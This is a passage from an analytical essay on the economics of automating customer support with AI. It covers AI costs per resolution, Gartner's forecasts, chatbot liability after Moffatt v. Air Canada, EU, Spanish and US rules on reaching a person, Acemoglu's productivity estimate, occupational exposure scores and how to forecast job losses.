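A flat price per resolution also saves more money on long contacts, but AI usually handles the short ones first. At $0.99 each, the boot shop would pay $495 a week for an AI agent to answer its 500 parcel questions. This would free 25 hours of work, which cost $538 at the American median wage. With Filipino workers at the top of the pay range, the same hours would cost $281, so the shop would lose money by automating them.

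Gartner (2026) predicted in January that a resolution by generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, because data centres are becoming more expensive, AI vendors will stop subsidising their prices, and harder problems use more computing and need expensive staff. Intercom's price would have to rise by about a third every year for four years to reach $3.

Model prices, however, have been falling. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents per million for GPT-4o mini, which did nearly as well on standard tests. Suppose an AI agent reads 50,000 tokens during a chat, counting the instructions, the order history and the conversation so far, which it rereads before each reply. That reading would have cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and less than one cent with GPT-4o mini. A hard case that needed a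 hundred times as much reading would still cost only 75 cents with GPT-4o mini. The strongest models cost much more per token, so the real figure could be higher, but the price of a given level of ability has fallen too fast for computing alone to make $3 likely.

Gartner's case is stronger on the other costs. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists the software that coordinates the AI agent's steps, the controls on what it may do, and the systems that fetch documents for it. Gartner also expects more than half of customer service organisations to double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent cut in staff. Its analyst Emily Potosky said in Gartner's March 2026 announcement that companies are "cutting agents to fund AI". If a department spends $7 on staff for every $1 on technology, doubling the technology budget uses up the savings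 from cutting a seventh of the staff.

*Gartner GenAI Cost Forecast Sparks Industry Pushback*, an article in Call Centre Helper, points out that the forecast contradicts many of Gartner's earlier predictions, and attributes poor returns more to badly aligned incentives between vendors and their customers than to the AI. That view comes from a vendor, but competition should restrain prices, because rivals could use freely downloadable models to undercut a vendor that tripled its price.

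Even if Gartner is right, $3 per resolved problem is well below the American wage cost of a single call. But that cost would protect many offshore workers, because only those near the top of the Philippine pay range earn more than $3 per resolved problem.

AI can also make offshore workers more competitive. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments at a large online retailer that sells to more than 100 countries. The retailer uses English-speaking workers in the Philippines to answer many customers who don't speak English, because native speakers in each market cost about three times as much. When AI translated these chats in both directions, customer satisfaction rose by 5.2%, according to the retailer's analysts, who did not report whether the change was statistically significant. A firm with such a tool has less reason to employ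 native speakers, so jobs would move from Europe or Latin America to Manila.

### Connecting AI to old systems

Ashish Nagar's explanation for slow automation was "It's the API, not the AI." An API lets one program operate another, and many companies' billing or warehouse systems have no good one. Baker Johnson, an executive at the contact-centre software firm UJET, similarly blamed poor service on "outdated, siloed systems" in Smart Customer Service's *Bill Seeks to Protect Americans’ Access to U.S.-Based Customer Service*. Both men sell software to contact centres, so they have reason to blame a customer's old systems rather than their own products. Still, their explanation fits the boots refund, which needed two database edits that conversation alone could not make.

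Connecting the systems costs roughly the same however many contacts the AI handles. Suppose the work costs $500,000 and lasts three years. A company whose AI agent resolves a million contacts a year would pay 17 cents per contact. The boot shop, with 26,000 a year, would pay $6.41, more than the wages for an average call. Small firms will therefore have to wait until the makers of their shop or payment software build the connections for everybody.

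Nagar told UC Today that he expects customer service employment to fall by 10% to 30% over the next five to ten years, depending on the sector. He compared the change to companies' move from their own servers to cloud computing, which took more than ten years. His forecast implies an annual decline of between 1% and nearly 7%, and the recent American decline of just under 5% a year is already in the upper half of that range.

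Integration slows substitution, but only temporarily, because companies keep the connections they build and AI that writes software well should make new ones cheaper. A forecaster could reasonably treat integration as a delay of several years for a large company and longer for a small one.

### Does cheaper support create more support?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new uses. According to Rogelberg, Torsten Slok of Apollo thinks that falling costs are likewise leading companies to buy more call-centre work. Slok's argument from unemployment rates is weak.

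Whether employment rises depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the number of contacts rises when the cost of a contact falls by 1%. If an assist tool raises output per hour by a fraction p, the cost per contact falls in proportion, and

hours of work = (1 + p)^(elasticity − 1)

relative to the hours before. With the 15% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, hours fall by 13% if demand does not respond at all, and by 7% at an elasticity of 0.5. They stay the same at an elasticity of 1 and rise by 7% at 1.5. Jevons' result therefore needs an elasticity above 1.

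Demand must grow more to preserve people's hours when AI handles contacts itself. If AI takes over half the work at a fifth of the cost, the average cost of service falls by 40%. Contacts would have to double to give people as many hours as before, which takes a demand elasticity of about 1.4. This assumes the new contacts are as hard as the old ones. If most are simple questions, the AI will answer them and people will gain few hours.

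Nobody appears to have published a measured elasticity of demand for customer support. It would be hard to measure because customers rarely pay for support. They spend time and effort on it, so when the firm's costs fall, customers benefit only if it answers faster or opens longer. There is also reason to expect a weak response, because a large part of support work is failure demand, meaning contacts caused by the firm's mistakes or delays. Making it easier to complain about late refunds doesn't cause more of them. Questions before a purchase and requests for advice probably respond more.

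The steady growth of Philippine outsourcing, Slok's main evidence, could come from offshoring alone. If cheaper AI were driving it, one would expect growth to speed up as AI improved, but the industry expects it to slow in 2026. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when software removes language barriers, which better explains why AI might help offshore workers. She was commenting on a study of eBay in which machine translation of listings raised exports by 17.5%. Easier trade in labour would move jobs between countries without necessarily adding to the world total.

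### Answering shoppers whom nobody served

Fang and colleagues provide the clearest case of AI doing support work that no employee had been doing. The online retailer they studied used its limited human staff only for problems after a purchase, so shoppers who asked about its own products before buying got an automatic message that no service was available. In September and October 2023, the retailer randomly gave two-thirds of 44,614 such shoppers an AI chatbot instead.

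Sales per shopper rose by 16.3%, or 27 cents, nearly all because more people bought. The share of shoppers who bought rose by 1.3 percentage points from about 6%, while buyers spent no more than before. Returns did not rise significantly, and there was weak evidence that buyers rated their purchases higher.

The automatic message might have annoyed shoppers and caused some of the effect, so the researchers ran further comparisons. The chatbot did about as well as human workers. A chatbot that could pass shoppers to a person raised sales by 25% over no service and by 11.5% over people alone, although the evidence for the second figure is weak. Two of the researchers were consultants to the retailer at the time and a third worked there.

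The results also suggest why the retailer had not hired people for this. Sales with the chatbot were 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human service, which implies that human service alone would have raised sales by about 12%, or 20 cents per shopper. Only part of that is profit, so even a low-paid worker would usually have cost more than they brought in. The chatbot would also have lost money at Intercom's price of $0.99, but the retailer's own technical team had built it.

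No worker lost a job to the chatbot, and it replaced no work that the retailer would otherwise have paid for. It may have created a little work, because the combined version connected some shoppers with human staff when they would previously have heard from nobody, and extra orders bring extra questions about delivery. But if one order in ten led to a contact, 1.3 extra orders per hundred shoppers would add only about one contact for every 770 shoppers.

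The same retailer used AI to contest chargebacks, in which a customer asks a bank to reverse a card payment. Sellers left more than half of these disputes unanswered, and three to five outsourced workers then handled them, mostly by sending standard templates because they had no time for more. An AI agent replaced these workers and raised the success rate by 15%, according to the retailer, and removed the need for manual work. The agent replaced at most five people, but an estimate of the workers needed to contest every dispute properly would be far higher.

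Claims that an AI agent does "the work of" some number of people, such as Klarna's, generally have this problem. The number is based on the contacts the software handles, including those the firm would have left unanswered if it had to pay a person for each one.

### Who pays for a wrong answer?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the airline argued that it was not responsible for information its chatbot had given. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

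The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But other companies would find its reasoning hard to avoid, since a company is responsible for what is on its website whether a person or a program wrote it. A firm that lets an AI agent promise refunds therefore pays for the agent's mistakes, which gives it a reason to limit the agent to standard cases, as Alibaba did.

The C$650 payout was worth about US$480. An AI agent that charges $0.99 for a contact that would have cost $5.10 in American wages saves about $4, so one such payout in every 120 contacts would cancel the saving. Few firms would deploy software that failed that often, and most customers who get a wrong answer never go to a tribunal. The refunds that firms grant quietly and the customers they lose probably cost them more than tribunal payouts.

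Firms are also liable for what their workers tell customers, so liability favours people only while they make fewer or cheaper mistakes than the software. Once an AI agent is more accurate, liability becomes a reason to use it. Regulated work such as financial advice may be an exception, because a regulator may want a named person to answer for a decision.

### The right to reach a person

Trade reports have overstated what the law requires. Gamlem and Mitchell wrote in *Is AI taking CX jobs?* that the EU's AI Act would mandate "the right to talk to a human" from later in 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, the Act requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or decide who gets public benefits. Ordinary support chatbots are not among them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment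 had postponed the oversight duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The EU's right to a person comes from a directive on financial contracts that people sign online or by phone, which lets a customer who is dealing with a chatbot ask for human intervention. A person must be available before the contract, during its term and when it is renewed, and the rules apply from 19 June 2026, according to CMS Law-Now's *EU publishes directive on distance financial services contracts in Official Journal* (2023). Each country has to write the rules into its own law, as Ireland did this year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026). The European Parliament's summary describes the purpose as helping customers to understand how a contract affects their finances, so the right may not cover somebody who wants to know why a card payment failed.

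The EU may add more rules. The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission (2026) published on 11 November, deals mainly with manipulative design, influencer marketing and personalised advertising. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a general ban on online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cases. The ban might cover a chatbot designed to hide how to reach a person, but that is a guess. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after they enter into force.

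Spain has gone much further with its customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (2025), published in the official gazette (BOE) in December 2025. The law covers large companies and suppliers of basic services of any size, such as water, energy and transport, although sector rules take precedence in finance and telecoms. A company may not use automated answering as its only form of service. Its chatbots must let customers ask for a person at any point, and it must answer 95% of those requests in under three minutes "on average", an odd combination of a percentage and an average. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to Garrigues' *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection*, so there is no experience of the law in practice yet.

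Spain's time limit matters as much as the right to speak to a person. A company that must offer a person but may keep customers waiting for 40 minutes can count on most of them going back to the chatbot. With a three-minute limit, it needs enough workers for busy periods. The law also requires basic services to take reports of interruptions at any hour. Companies operating in regions with a second official language, such as Catalan, must serve customers in it on request. Small teams that work nights or serve customers in less-used languages need the most spare workers. The rules apply wherever the workers are, so they protect jobs abroad as much as jobs in Spain.

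Gartner predicted in January that rules of this kind would raise the volume of contacts that people handle by 30% by 2028. In the invented support centre, people handle 66 contacts after the AI agent arrives, including those from growth and returning customers. A 30% rise adds about 20 easy contacts, which take 99 minutes, but saves about 32 minutes on customers whom the AI would have sent back anyway. Human work therefore rises from 830 minutes to about 897, nearly the same as the 900 minutes before automation.

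So rules on access could cancel the whole saving only if more than a third of the AI agent's customers (20 of 55) asked for a person instead. That seems high as a worldwide average, because Spain's law and the financial directive cover a small part of the world's customers, and many companies already let customers ask for a person. Gartner gave no data for its estimate.

### Limits on offshore call centres

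American proposals have focused on where call-centre workers are located. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and internet companies, voted on 26 March 2026 to seek comment on proposed rules, including one requiring call takers to be proficient in American Standard English. The FCC (2026) said it wanted to bring call-centre jobs back to the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Limit Offshore Customer Service* (2026) describes a possible 30% cap on the share of calls handled offshore. Workers abroad would have to disclose their location at the start of each call and transfer customers to an American worker on request.

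CX Network's *FCC votes to make call centers great again* wrongly reported that the commission "now requires" some of this. Replies to comments were due on 22 June, and some parties asked for more time, according to Cahill's *FCC Seeks to Regulate Use of Offshore Call Centers* (2026). No final order seems to have followed.

A Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would cover more industries. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, it would require call-centre workers to disclose their location or the use of AI, and to transfer customers to an American call centre on request. The government would list employers that move call centres abroad and bar them from new federal awards. The last action in the bill's U.S. Congress record (2025) is its referral to a committee in July 2025.

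Limits on offshoring could speed up automation. A phone company might now use Filipino workers because they cost less per call than either American workers or AI. If it had to bring those calls home, it would choose between an American worker at about $5 a call and an AI agent at perhaps $1 to $3. Many of the calls would go to software unless the rule also restricted AI, as the Senate bill does in part.

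### What customers say and what they do

About 70% of Americans find automated phone systems frustrating compared with human representatives, according to CBS News (2025). That figure mostly reflects experience with older phone menus, and it measures annoyance rather than which option people choose. Most customers in Gartner's 2023 survey had used self-service, although it seldom solved their problem. Some had no alternative, since companies often make the phone number hard to find. Still, many people will evidently try software first if it is quick.

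Experiments on real customers had mixed results. Shoppers at the online retailer bought as much after talking to a chatbot as after talking to a person, but Taobao customers rated the AI agent's chats well below those of workers. The kind of contact may explain the difference, since a shopper with a question about sizes wants a quick answer, while somebody with a missing refund wants a person who will take responsibility for it. The experiments also measured different things, purchases and ratings, and people can dislike a conversation and still buy the product.

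A better test would tell customers the current wait for a person, offer them an immediate answer from AI instead, and record which they choose for different problems. Neither experiment did this. Firms must have such data, but have little reason to publish it.

Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, told Rogelberg that some companies would keep offering human service as part of their brand even if AI could handle complex issues, because being served by a person makes customers feel seen. Klarna, for example, has promised customers that they can always reach a person. Nagar expects distrust to last longest in healthcare, finance and insurance, and asked whether a parent would accept a treatment plan for a sick child from an AI on the phone.

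Better AI will remove some of this resistance, particularly the part caused by years of bad phone menus. The rest would set a minimum number of jobs, probably a low one. If AI could handle every contact in the invented centre and one customer in ten still insisted on a person, human work would be about 13% of its original level, including the 3% for oversight. If a third insisted, it would be about 36%. A legal right to reach a person works the same way, since its cost to a firm depends on how much customers use it.

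Growth in demand will protect fewer jobs as AI improves, because people handle a shrinking share of each extra contact. When AI does 28% of the work, 10% more contacts add work equal to about 7% of the original staff hours, compared with 2% when AI does 80%.

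## What can support work tell us about other jobs?

Forecasts for the whole economy already use evidence from support centres. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years. He averaged two measured savings from AI, one of which came from the software firm whose support workers Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. His widely quoted figure for the United States therefore rests partly on data from workers based mostly in the Philippines who used a GPT-3 tool.

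### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relied on Hulten's theorem. By this theorem, a saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the saving times that activity's share of GDP. If haircuts made up 1% of GDP and became 10% cheaper to provide, productivity would rise by 0.1%. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, writes the calculation for AI as four factors:

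productivity gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that worth automating × labour's share of costs × labour saved per task

Acemoglu put 19.9% of work in the exposed group, using scores explained below. He assumed that firms would find 23% of it worth automating within ten years, a share he took from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images). Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, and he assumed that AI saves 27% of that labour cost. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. The blog post puts labour's share, the least disputed of the four numbers, at about 65%, which would raise the result to 0.80%.

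The 27% is the average of a 14% gain in the first version of the support study and a 40% saving in an experiment where professionals wrote documents with ChatGPT. The 40% is time saved, but the 14% is extra output per hour, which saves only 12% of the time. Correcting this lowers the average to 26% and the result to 0.64%, so the error makes little difference. The choice of studies matters far more, as shown in the next table, which changes only the labour saving and keeps Acemoglu's other three numbers fixed.

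| Where the saving comes from | Labour saved | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's average of two studies | 27% | 0.66% |
| The American support study alone | 13% | 0.32% |
| Alibaba's assist tool, workers free to ignore it | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Alibaba's assist tool, used in every chat | 4.1% | 0.10% |
| Alibaba's AI agent, all the chats it could take | 15.5% | 0.38% |
| Alibaba's AI agent, only the chats it finished alone | 48% | 1.2% |
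| AI agent at $0.99 replacing a $5.10 American call | 81% | 2.0% |

The results differ by a factor of more than 70, though every row except the first describes the same occupation. The Alibaba rows are also based on the assumption that shorter chats reduce the amount of paid work, which Wang and colleagues did not show.

The lower rows are misleading on their own, because an AI agent saves more on each task but can complete fewer tasks. With an agent that saves 81%, the gain is still Acemoglu's 0.66% if firms can use it for just under 8% of exposed work instead of 23%. If they could use it for all exposed work, the gain would be about 8.6%. Alibaba's agent finished only about 2% of chats in 2024. The share of work that AI can finish is therefore the figure most worth debating, and a study of image software is weak evidence for it.

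Other forecasters have used Acemoglu's framework with larger inputs, including Penn Wharton Budget Model in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). According to International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), Penn Wharton's economists assumed that AI affects 10% of GDP at first and 15% after two decades, with labour savings of 25% rising perhaps to 40%. With Acemoglu's labour share, these assumptions give gains of about 1.3% and 3.2%. According to *AI Economics*, a much higher estimate from Anthropic differs from Acemoglu's almost entirely in the saving per task. The post attributes Acemoglu's lower saving to controlled lab experiments, but half of that average came from a working support centre, where the saving was smaller.

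Support matters to these forecasts as a sample of office work, because the occupation is small. At the median wage, America's 2.6 million customer service representatives earn about $116 billion a year, roughly 0.4% of GDP. Even if free software replaced all of them, the theorem implies a one-off productivity gain of about 0.4%.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the estimate leaves out the most important channels, such as AI speeding up research. The objection is fair if 0.66% is read as the total effect of AI, and evidence from call centres cannot settle it. We can also learn little about jobs from the estimate, because it measures the resources saved, which may or may not be put to other work.

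### How well do exposure scores predict employment?

Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from an exposure score, as do most rankings of occupations by risk. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes how Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in a project led from OpenAI, built the most cited score in 2023. They started from a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. For every task, human judges and a language model decided whether access to such a model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do that, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with two equally important tasks, one scoring 1 and the other 0.5, scores 0.75.

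Support shows that exposure judgements can be far from measured savings. Brookings counted 86% of support tasks as exposed, yet the assist tools shortened chats by only 1% to 9% in the two centres where researchers measured the effect. The tools were older than the model the judges had in mind, but that can't explain all of the difference, because even a worker who gets a perfect reply in one second has to wait for the customer to read it.

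Newer scores often repeat older ones, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) introduces an index of how much of each occupation an AI agent could take over. Its designers said in advance that a correlation above 0.80 with the Eloundou scores would mean their index added little, and the correlation was 0.93. The index also had a correlation of 0.89 with an earlier score by Edward Felten and colleagues, who asked 2,000 online workers which human abilities ten AI applications could help with, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

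Scores also go out of date. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) calls them "dated measurements of a moving capability frontier". When the tasks were rated again in 2026, this time with evidence requested, fewer depended on extra software, because current systems can browse and use tools themselves, but far more counted as not exposed at all. Workers' own reports of using AI also match the scores only loosely. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.28 across 333 occupations, even after correcting the scores for measurement error.

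In 2026 Anthropic published a measure based partly on what people do with Claude. It counts a task as covered if a language model could speed it up and Claude's users do it often enough at work. Tasks that software automates get full weight, and tasks where it helps a person get half. Computer programmers rank first, with 75% of their tasks covered. Customer service representatives rank second, largely because companies send support tasks to Claude through their own software, and are ahead of data entry clerks at 67%. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks across computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covers only 33%.

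Anthropic compared this measure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 points of coverage, while the Eloundou scores alone showed no relationship with projected growth. This is agreement between two forecasts, and the government's forecast for support was far too slow. The relationship is also fragile. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) ran a similar comparison using each occupation's share of Claude conversations. The relationship was positive in data from December 2024 and negative in data from November 2025, and neither result was distinguishable from zero.

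Actual employment gives a clearer test of the exposure scores, but the slower growth in exposed occupations appears to predate ChatGPT. In a regression by Meng and Chen, occupations with higher observed exposure grew more slowly between May 2022 and May 2025, by 2.7% for each standard deviation (18 points of coverage). They found a similar gap of 1.6% between 2016 and 2019, although it could be due to chance. When they compared occupations only within the same broad group, the recent gap shrank to 0.7%, with a standard error of 0.8. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, sorted tasks by whether people produce a first version of something or judge whether it is correct. White-collar occupations with more of the first kind of task have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022.

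An exposure score can therefore look predictive because it picks out jobs that were already in decline. For support, the score correctly predicted the direction of the change in employment but not its size. Support scores nearly four standard deviations above an occupation with no coverage, so Meng and Chen's smaller estimate implies about 3% less growth over three years, whereas American support employment fell by 9% in two years.

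Anthropic also found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, but it could only have detected a rise of about one percentage point or more. That quarter contains roughly 40 million people, so if all 130,000 representatives whose jobs disappeared in the year to May 2025 had stayed unemployed, they would have raised its unemployment rate by only about 0.3 points.

Few exposure scores come with a testable prediction, but an index of exposure to AI agents published in April 2026 does. It covers 236 occupations, mostly office, sales and health jobs, in five American metropolitan areas. For the year to May 2024, its scores had almost no correlation with changes in employment (rank correlation −0.04). Its designers predicted that the correlation would be stronger than −0.15 for the year to May 2025, and promised to report the result either way.

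The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the data on 15 May 2026 in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Nobody seems to have published the promised result, so the prediction remains unchecked. The national figures offer only a hint. According to Bloomberg Tax, customer service representatives had the largest losses among exposed occupations, but they are not among the twenty occupations that the index scored highest, which include credit analysts and judges. Even if the prediction proved correct, it would mean little for any single occupation, since a correlation of −0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in the rankings.

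Exposure scores are useful for deciding which occupations to study. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses several of them this way, sorting occupations into four broad categories alongside its projections while calling AI's effects on employment "highly uncertain". Nobody has successfully tested a way to convert these scores into numbers of lost jobs.

### How typical is support?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that call centres would be automated early. He was looking for jobs made up of short, similar tasks that are done entirely on a computer and need little outside context. A call-centre worker takes a call, changes some database entries and takes the next call. He did not expect full automation at first, but imagined AI handling 80% of the volume and passing the rest to people, who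 would also supervise small teams of AIs.

Karpathy's 80% would remove less work than it seems to. In the invented centre, an AI agent that took all 60 easy contacts and 20 of the hard ones would leave 300 of the 900 minutes, a third of the work, before counting returning customers and oversight. Karpathy is right about how support compares with most office jobs, though. Taobao had about 38,000 support workers in 2024, all following the same written procedures. Ni and colleagues report that it received about 400,000 requests a day for help with orders. If Alibaba tries a new procedure on one chat in a hundred, it has 4,000 examples by evening and knows within days how many of those customers came back. A hospital manager's decisions leave no such record, and it may take years to find out which were good.

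Support centres can also cut jobs unusually easily when AI saves work, because their staff turnover is high and many of their workers are outsourced. A school or ministry that saved the same share of hours would take much longer to shrink without dismissals.

Other features make support harder to automate than its exposure score implies. An AI agent's mistakes go straight to the customer, whereas a colleague can correct a junior analyst's draft first. The customer may already be angry when the conversation starts. Solving many problems requires using an old billing or warehouse system that the AI agent can't operate. Karpathy's description of a closed task, with a worker, a customer and a database, fits the parcel questions well, but it fits the boots refund less well because that depended on an error in somebody else's records.

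Translation has fewer of these obstacles. Translators don't need access to the client's systems, and the client can have a translation checked before anyone else reads it. Clients can also stop ordering from freelancers without laying anyone off. A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that demand on online freelance platforms for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Support employment fell much less, although the platforms record orders rather than employment and cover only part of the market. The comparison suggests that much of the delay in replacing support workers comes from companies' systems, contracts and caution, rather than from limits on what AI can say to a customer.

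Software development, like customer support, has written records and quick feedback. Automated tests can show within minutes whether a change works, while checking for repeat contacts in support takes a week. Developers can also install AI tools themselves, while support workers have to wait for their employer to buy and connect an AI agent. But a programming project takes longer than a support call and requires knowledge of a large body of existing code. Anthropic's ranking of programmers above support is not strong evidence about which occupation AI will replace first, because developers are among Claude's heaviest users. A company whose programmers become faster may also want more software, but few companies want more customer complaints.

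Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues offer a way to compare support with other kinds of work. They rate a task on how much knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it requires, and call it complex if it is high on at least three. A parcel question is high on none. The boots refund is high on only two, context and dependence, so it counts as simple. Working out a child-support deduction in payroll software, as the American software firm's customers sometimes needed, might count as complex. Over 70% of the experiments Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed tested simple tasks.

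Acemoglu had a similar worry about his own estimate. Early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, so he lowered the estimate to 0.53% to allow for harder ones. That general caution seems right, but the time saved in support is not a reliable upper limit for other jobs, since professionals who wrote documents with ChatGPT saved about three times as much time as the support workers.

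### When people do the remaining tasks

Economists disagree about what happens to workers when AI takes over part of a job. In O-ring models, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a product is only as good as all of its parts together. If a job has five steps, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

success = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

where each q is the chance that one step goes right. Suppose a worker gets each step right 95% of the time. The whole job then succeeds 77% of the time. If software takes over three steps and gets each right 99% of the time, success rises to 88%. If the worker uses the time saved to do the other two steps more carefully and reaches 98% on each, it rises to 93%.

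The worker's care has also become more valuable. Before the software arrived, raising the success rate of one of her steps by a percentage point raised that of the whole job by 0.81 points. Now it adds 0.92 points, because fewer cases fail at the other steps. Automating part of a job can thus make the person who does the rest more valuable. According to Anthropic's summary of their 2025 paper, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb concluded that if jobs work like this, employment might respond only once AI has reached every task.

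Liu et al. (2025) emphasise how exposure to AI is spread across an occupation's tasks. When AI affects only a few tasks, workers can shift their effort to the others, which makes them more productive and can raise demand for their labour. If AI affects every task a little, they have no unaffected tasks to shift to. David Autor and Neil Thompson focus on expertise instead. When technology automates the easy tasks, the job becomes more specialised, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. When it automates the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

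Support fits the O-ring model within a single contact but not across contacts. The boots refund fails if nobody can edit the warehouse record, even if the conversation goes well, but a customer with a parcel question gets her answer whether or not the refund goes through. AI can therefore handle some contacts completely while people handle others, and a centre with 100 interchangeable workers can manage with 92 even though none of the 100 jobs has been fully automated. Partial automation can thus reduce support employment before AI can do every task.

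Like support tickets, insurance claims, IT help desk requests and loan applications arrive as queues of separate cases, so the support evidence should carry over fairly well to the jobs that handle them. It is a poor guide to a small firm's only bookkeeper. If software did 28% of her work, the firm could reduce its staffing only by cutting her hours, and would probably give her other work instead.

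Alibaba's trial of its AI agent is a small test of whether workers do better on the tasks that remain after automation. Workers whose easy chats went to the agent became slightly faster and better rated on their other chats, as O-ring models predict. But customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem, so the workers may have become more attentive without solving more. The agent also took under 6% of chats. Data from a firm that automates half its chats could show whether the gain grows as workers concentrate on fewer kinds of problem, or disappears because they deal with hard cases all day.

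Median pay for customer service representatives rose 13% in the two years to May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while average pay across all American occupations rose about 7%, from $65,470 to $69,770 a year. Autor and Thompson's model predicts rising pay and falling employment when technology takes over the easy tasks. But the figures would look the same if firms had hired fewer beginners, or if the lowest-paid jobs had moved abroad.

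Assist tools should push pay the other way, because they narrow the gap between new and experienced workers. To separate these effects, researchers would need to track the same workers' pay in centres that automated different shares of their contacts. If the O-ring account is right, pay should rise most for experienced workers in centres where AI has taken over the largest share of easy contacts. If the tools are making experience less valuable, those workers' pay should grow more slowly than newcomers' pay.

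## How should the effect of more capable agents be forecast?

The AI agent in the invented support centre has so far handled 50 of every 100 contacts, all of them easy, and cut human work by 7.8%. If the company installs a stronger agent, it might handle 90 contacts, made up of all 60 easy ones and 30 of the 40 hard ones. Before AI, workers spent 750 of their 900 minutes on those 90 contacts, so the share of handling time that AI takes over would rise from 28% to 83%.

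The other assumptions stay the same. A fifth of the customers the AI agent handles come back and each take eight minutes of a worker's time, contacts grow by 10%, and oversight takes 3% of the original hours. Human work then falls by 61%, or by 70% if only a tenth of those customers come back.

Eight minutes is too short for a repeat contact about a hard problem. Easy contacts took 60% longer the second time. If hard ones do too, each repeat takes 24 minutes and the cuts shrink to 49% and 64%. The next table uses the 24-minute figure, assumes that a fifth of customers come back, and shows how the centre changes as its AI agent goes from weak to strong.

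| Contacts the AI agent handles, out of 100 | Change in human work |
|---|---|
| 20 easy | +4.7% |
| 40 easy | −3.6% |
| 50 easy | −7.8% |
| 60 easy | −11.9% |
| 60 easy and 10 hard | −24.4% |
| 60 easy and 20 hard | −36.9% |
| 60 easy and 30 hard | −49.3% |

Having the AI agent handle ten more easy contacts saves about 4% of the original hours, while ten more hard ones save more than 12%. The weakest agent in the table saves less work than the growth in contacts adds, so the centre needs more staff than before.

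Small early effects are therefore a poor guide to later ones. A forecaster who saw the 7.8% cut in work at 50 contacts and scaled it in proportion would expect a 14% cut at 90, which is 35 points too low. Treating the share of contacts automated as the share of work removed overestimates the cut by 42 points at 50 contacts and 41 points at 90.

Real contacts come in more than two lengths, so the bend would be more gradual in practice. It could also come late and then happen quickly. If the hard contacts all need changes in a billing system that the AI agent can't access, the centre may stay at 60 contacts for years, even if the agent gets better at conversation, and then move most of the way to 90 within months of the agent gaining access.

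The centre could avoid dismissals even when its staffing needs fall fastest. If the AI agent took over ten more hard contacts each year, the centre would need between 14% and 20% fewer workers than the year before. With 30% annual attrition, it could make that reduction by hiring less.

### Making a forecast that can be scored

Several well-known predictions about support can't be scored because they lack a unit, a date or a dataset. The choice of unit matters more as AI improves, because measures such as contacts automated and hours saved diverge. The stronger AI agent automates 90% of contacts but removes about half the hours. Pay can also rise while employment falls. Between May 2023 and May 2025, the number of American customer service representatives fell by 9% and their median hourly pay rose by 13%, so the wage bill, estimated as jobs multiplied by median pay, rose by about 2%. A forecast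 that the wage bill would fall along with employment would have been wrong for those two years.

The forecaster then needs to estimate the trend without AI, since support employment was changing anyway. One candidate is the ten-year projection from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Its economists estimate how much each industry will produce and how much labour that takes, then divide the labour among occupations. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, they assume that technology will progress as it has in the past. They regard the result as what would happen if their assumptions held, not as a forecast.

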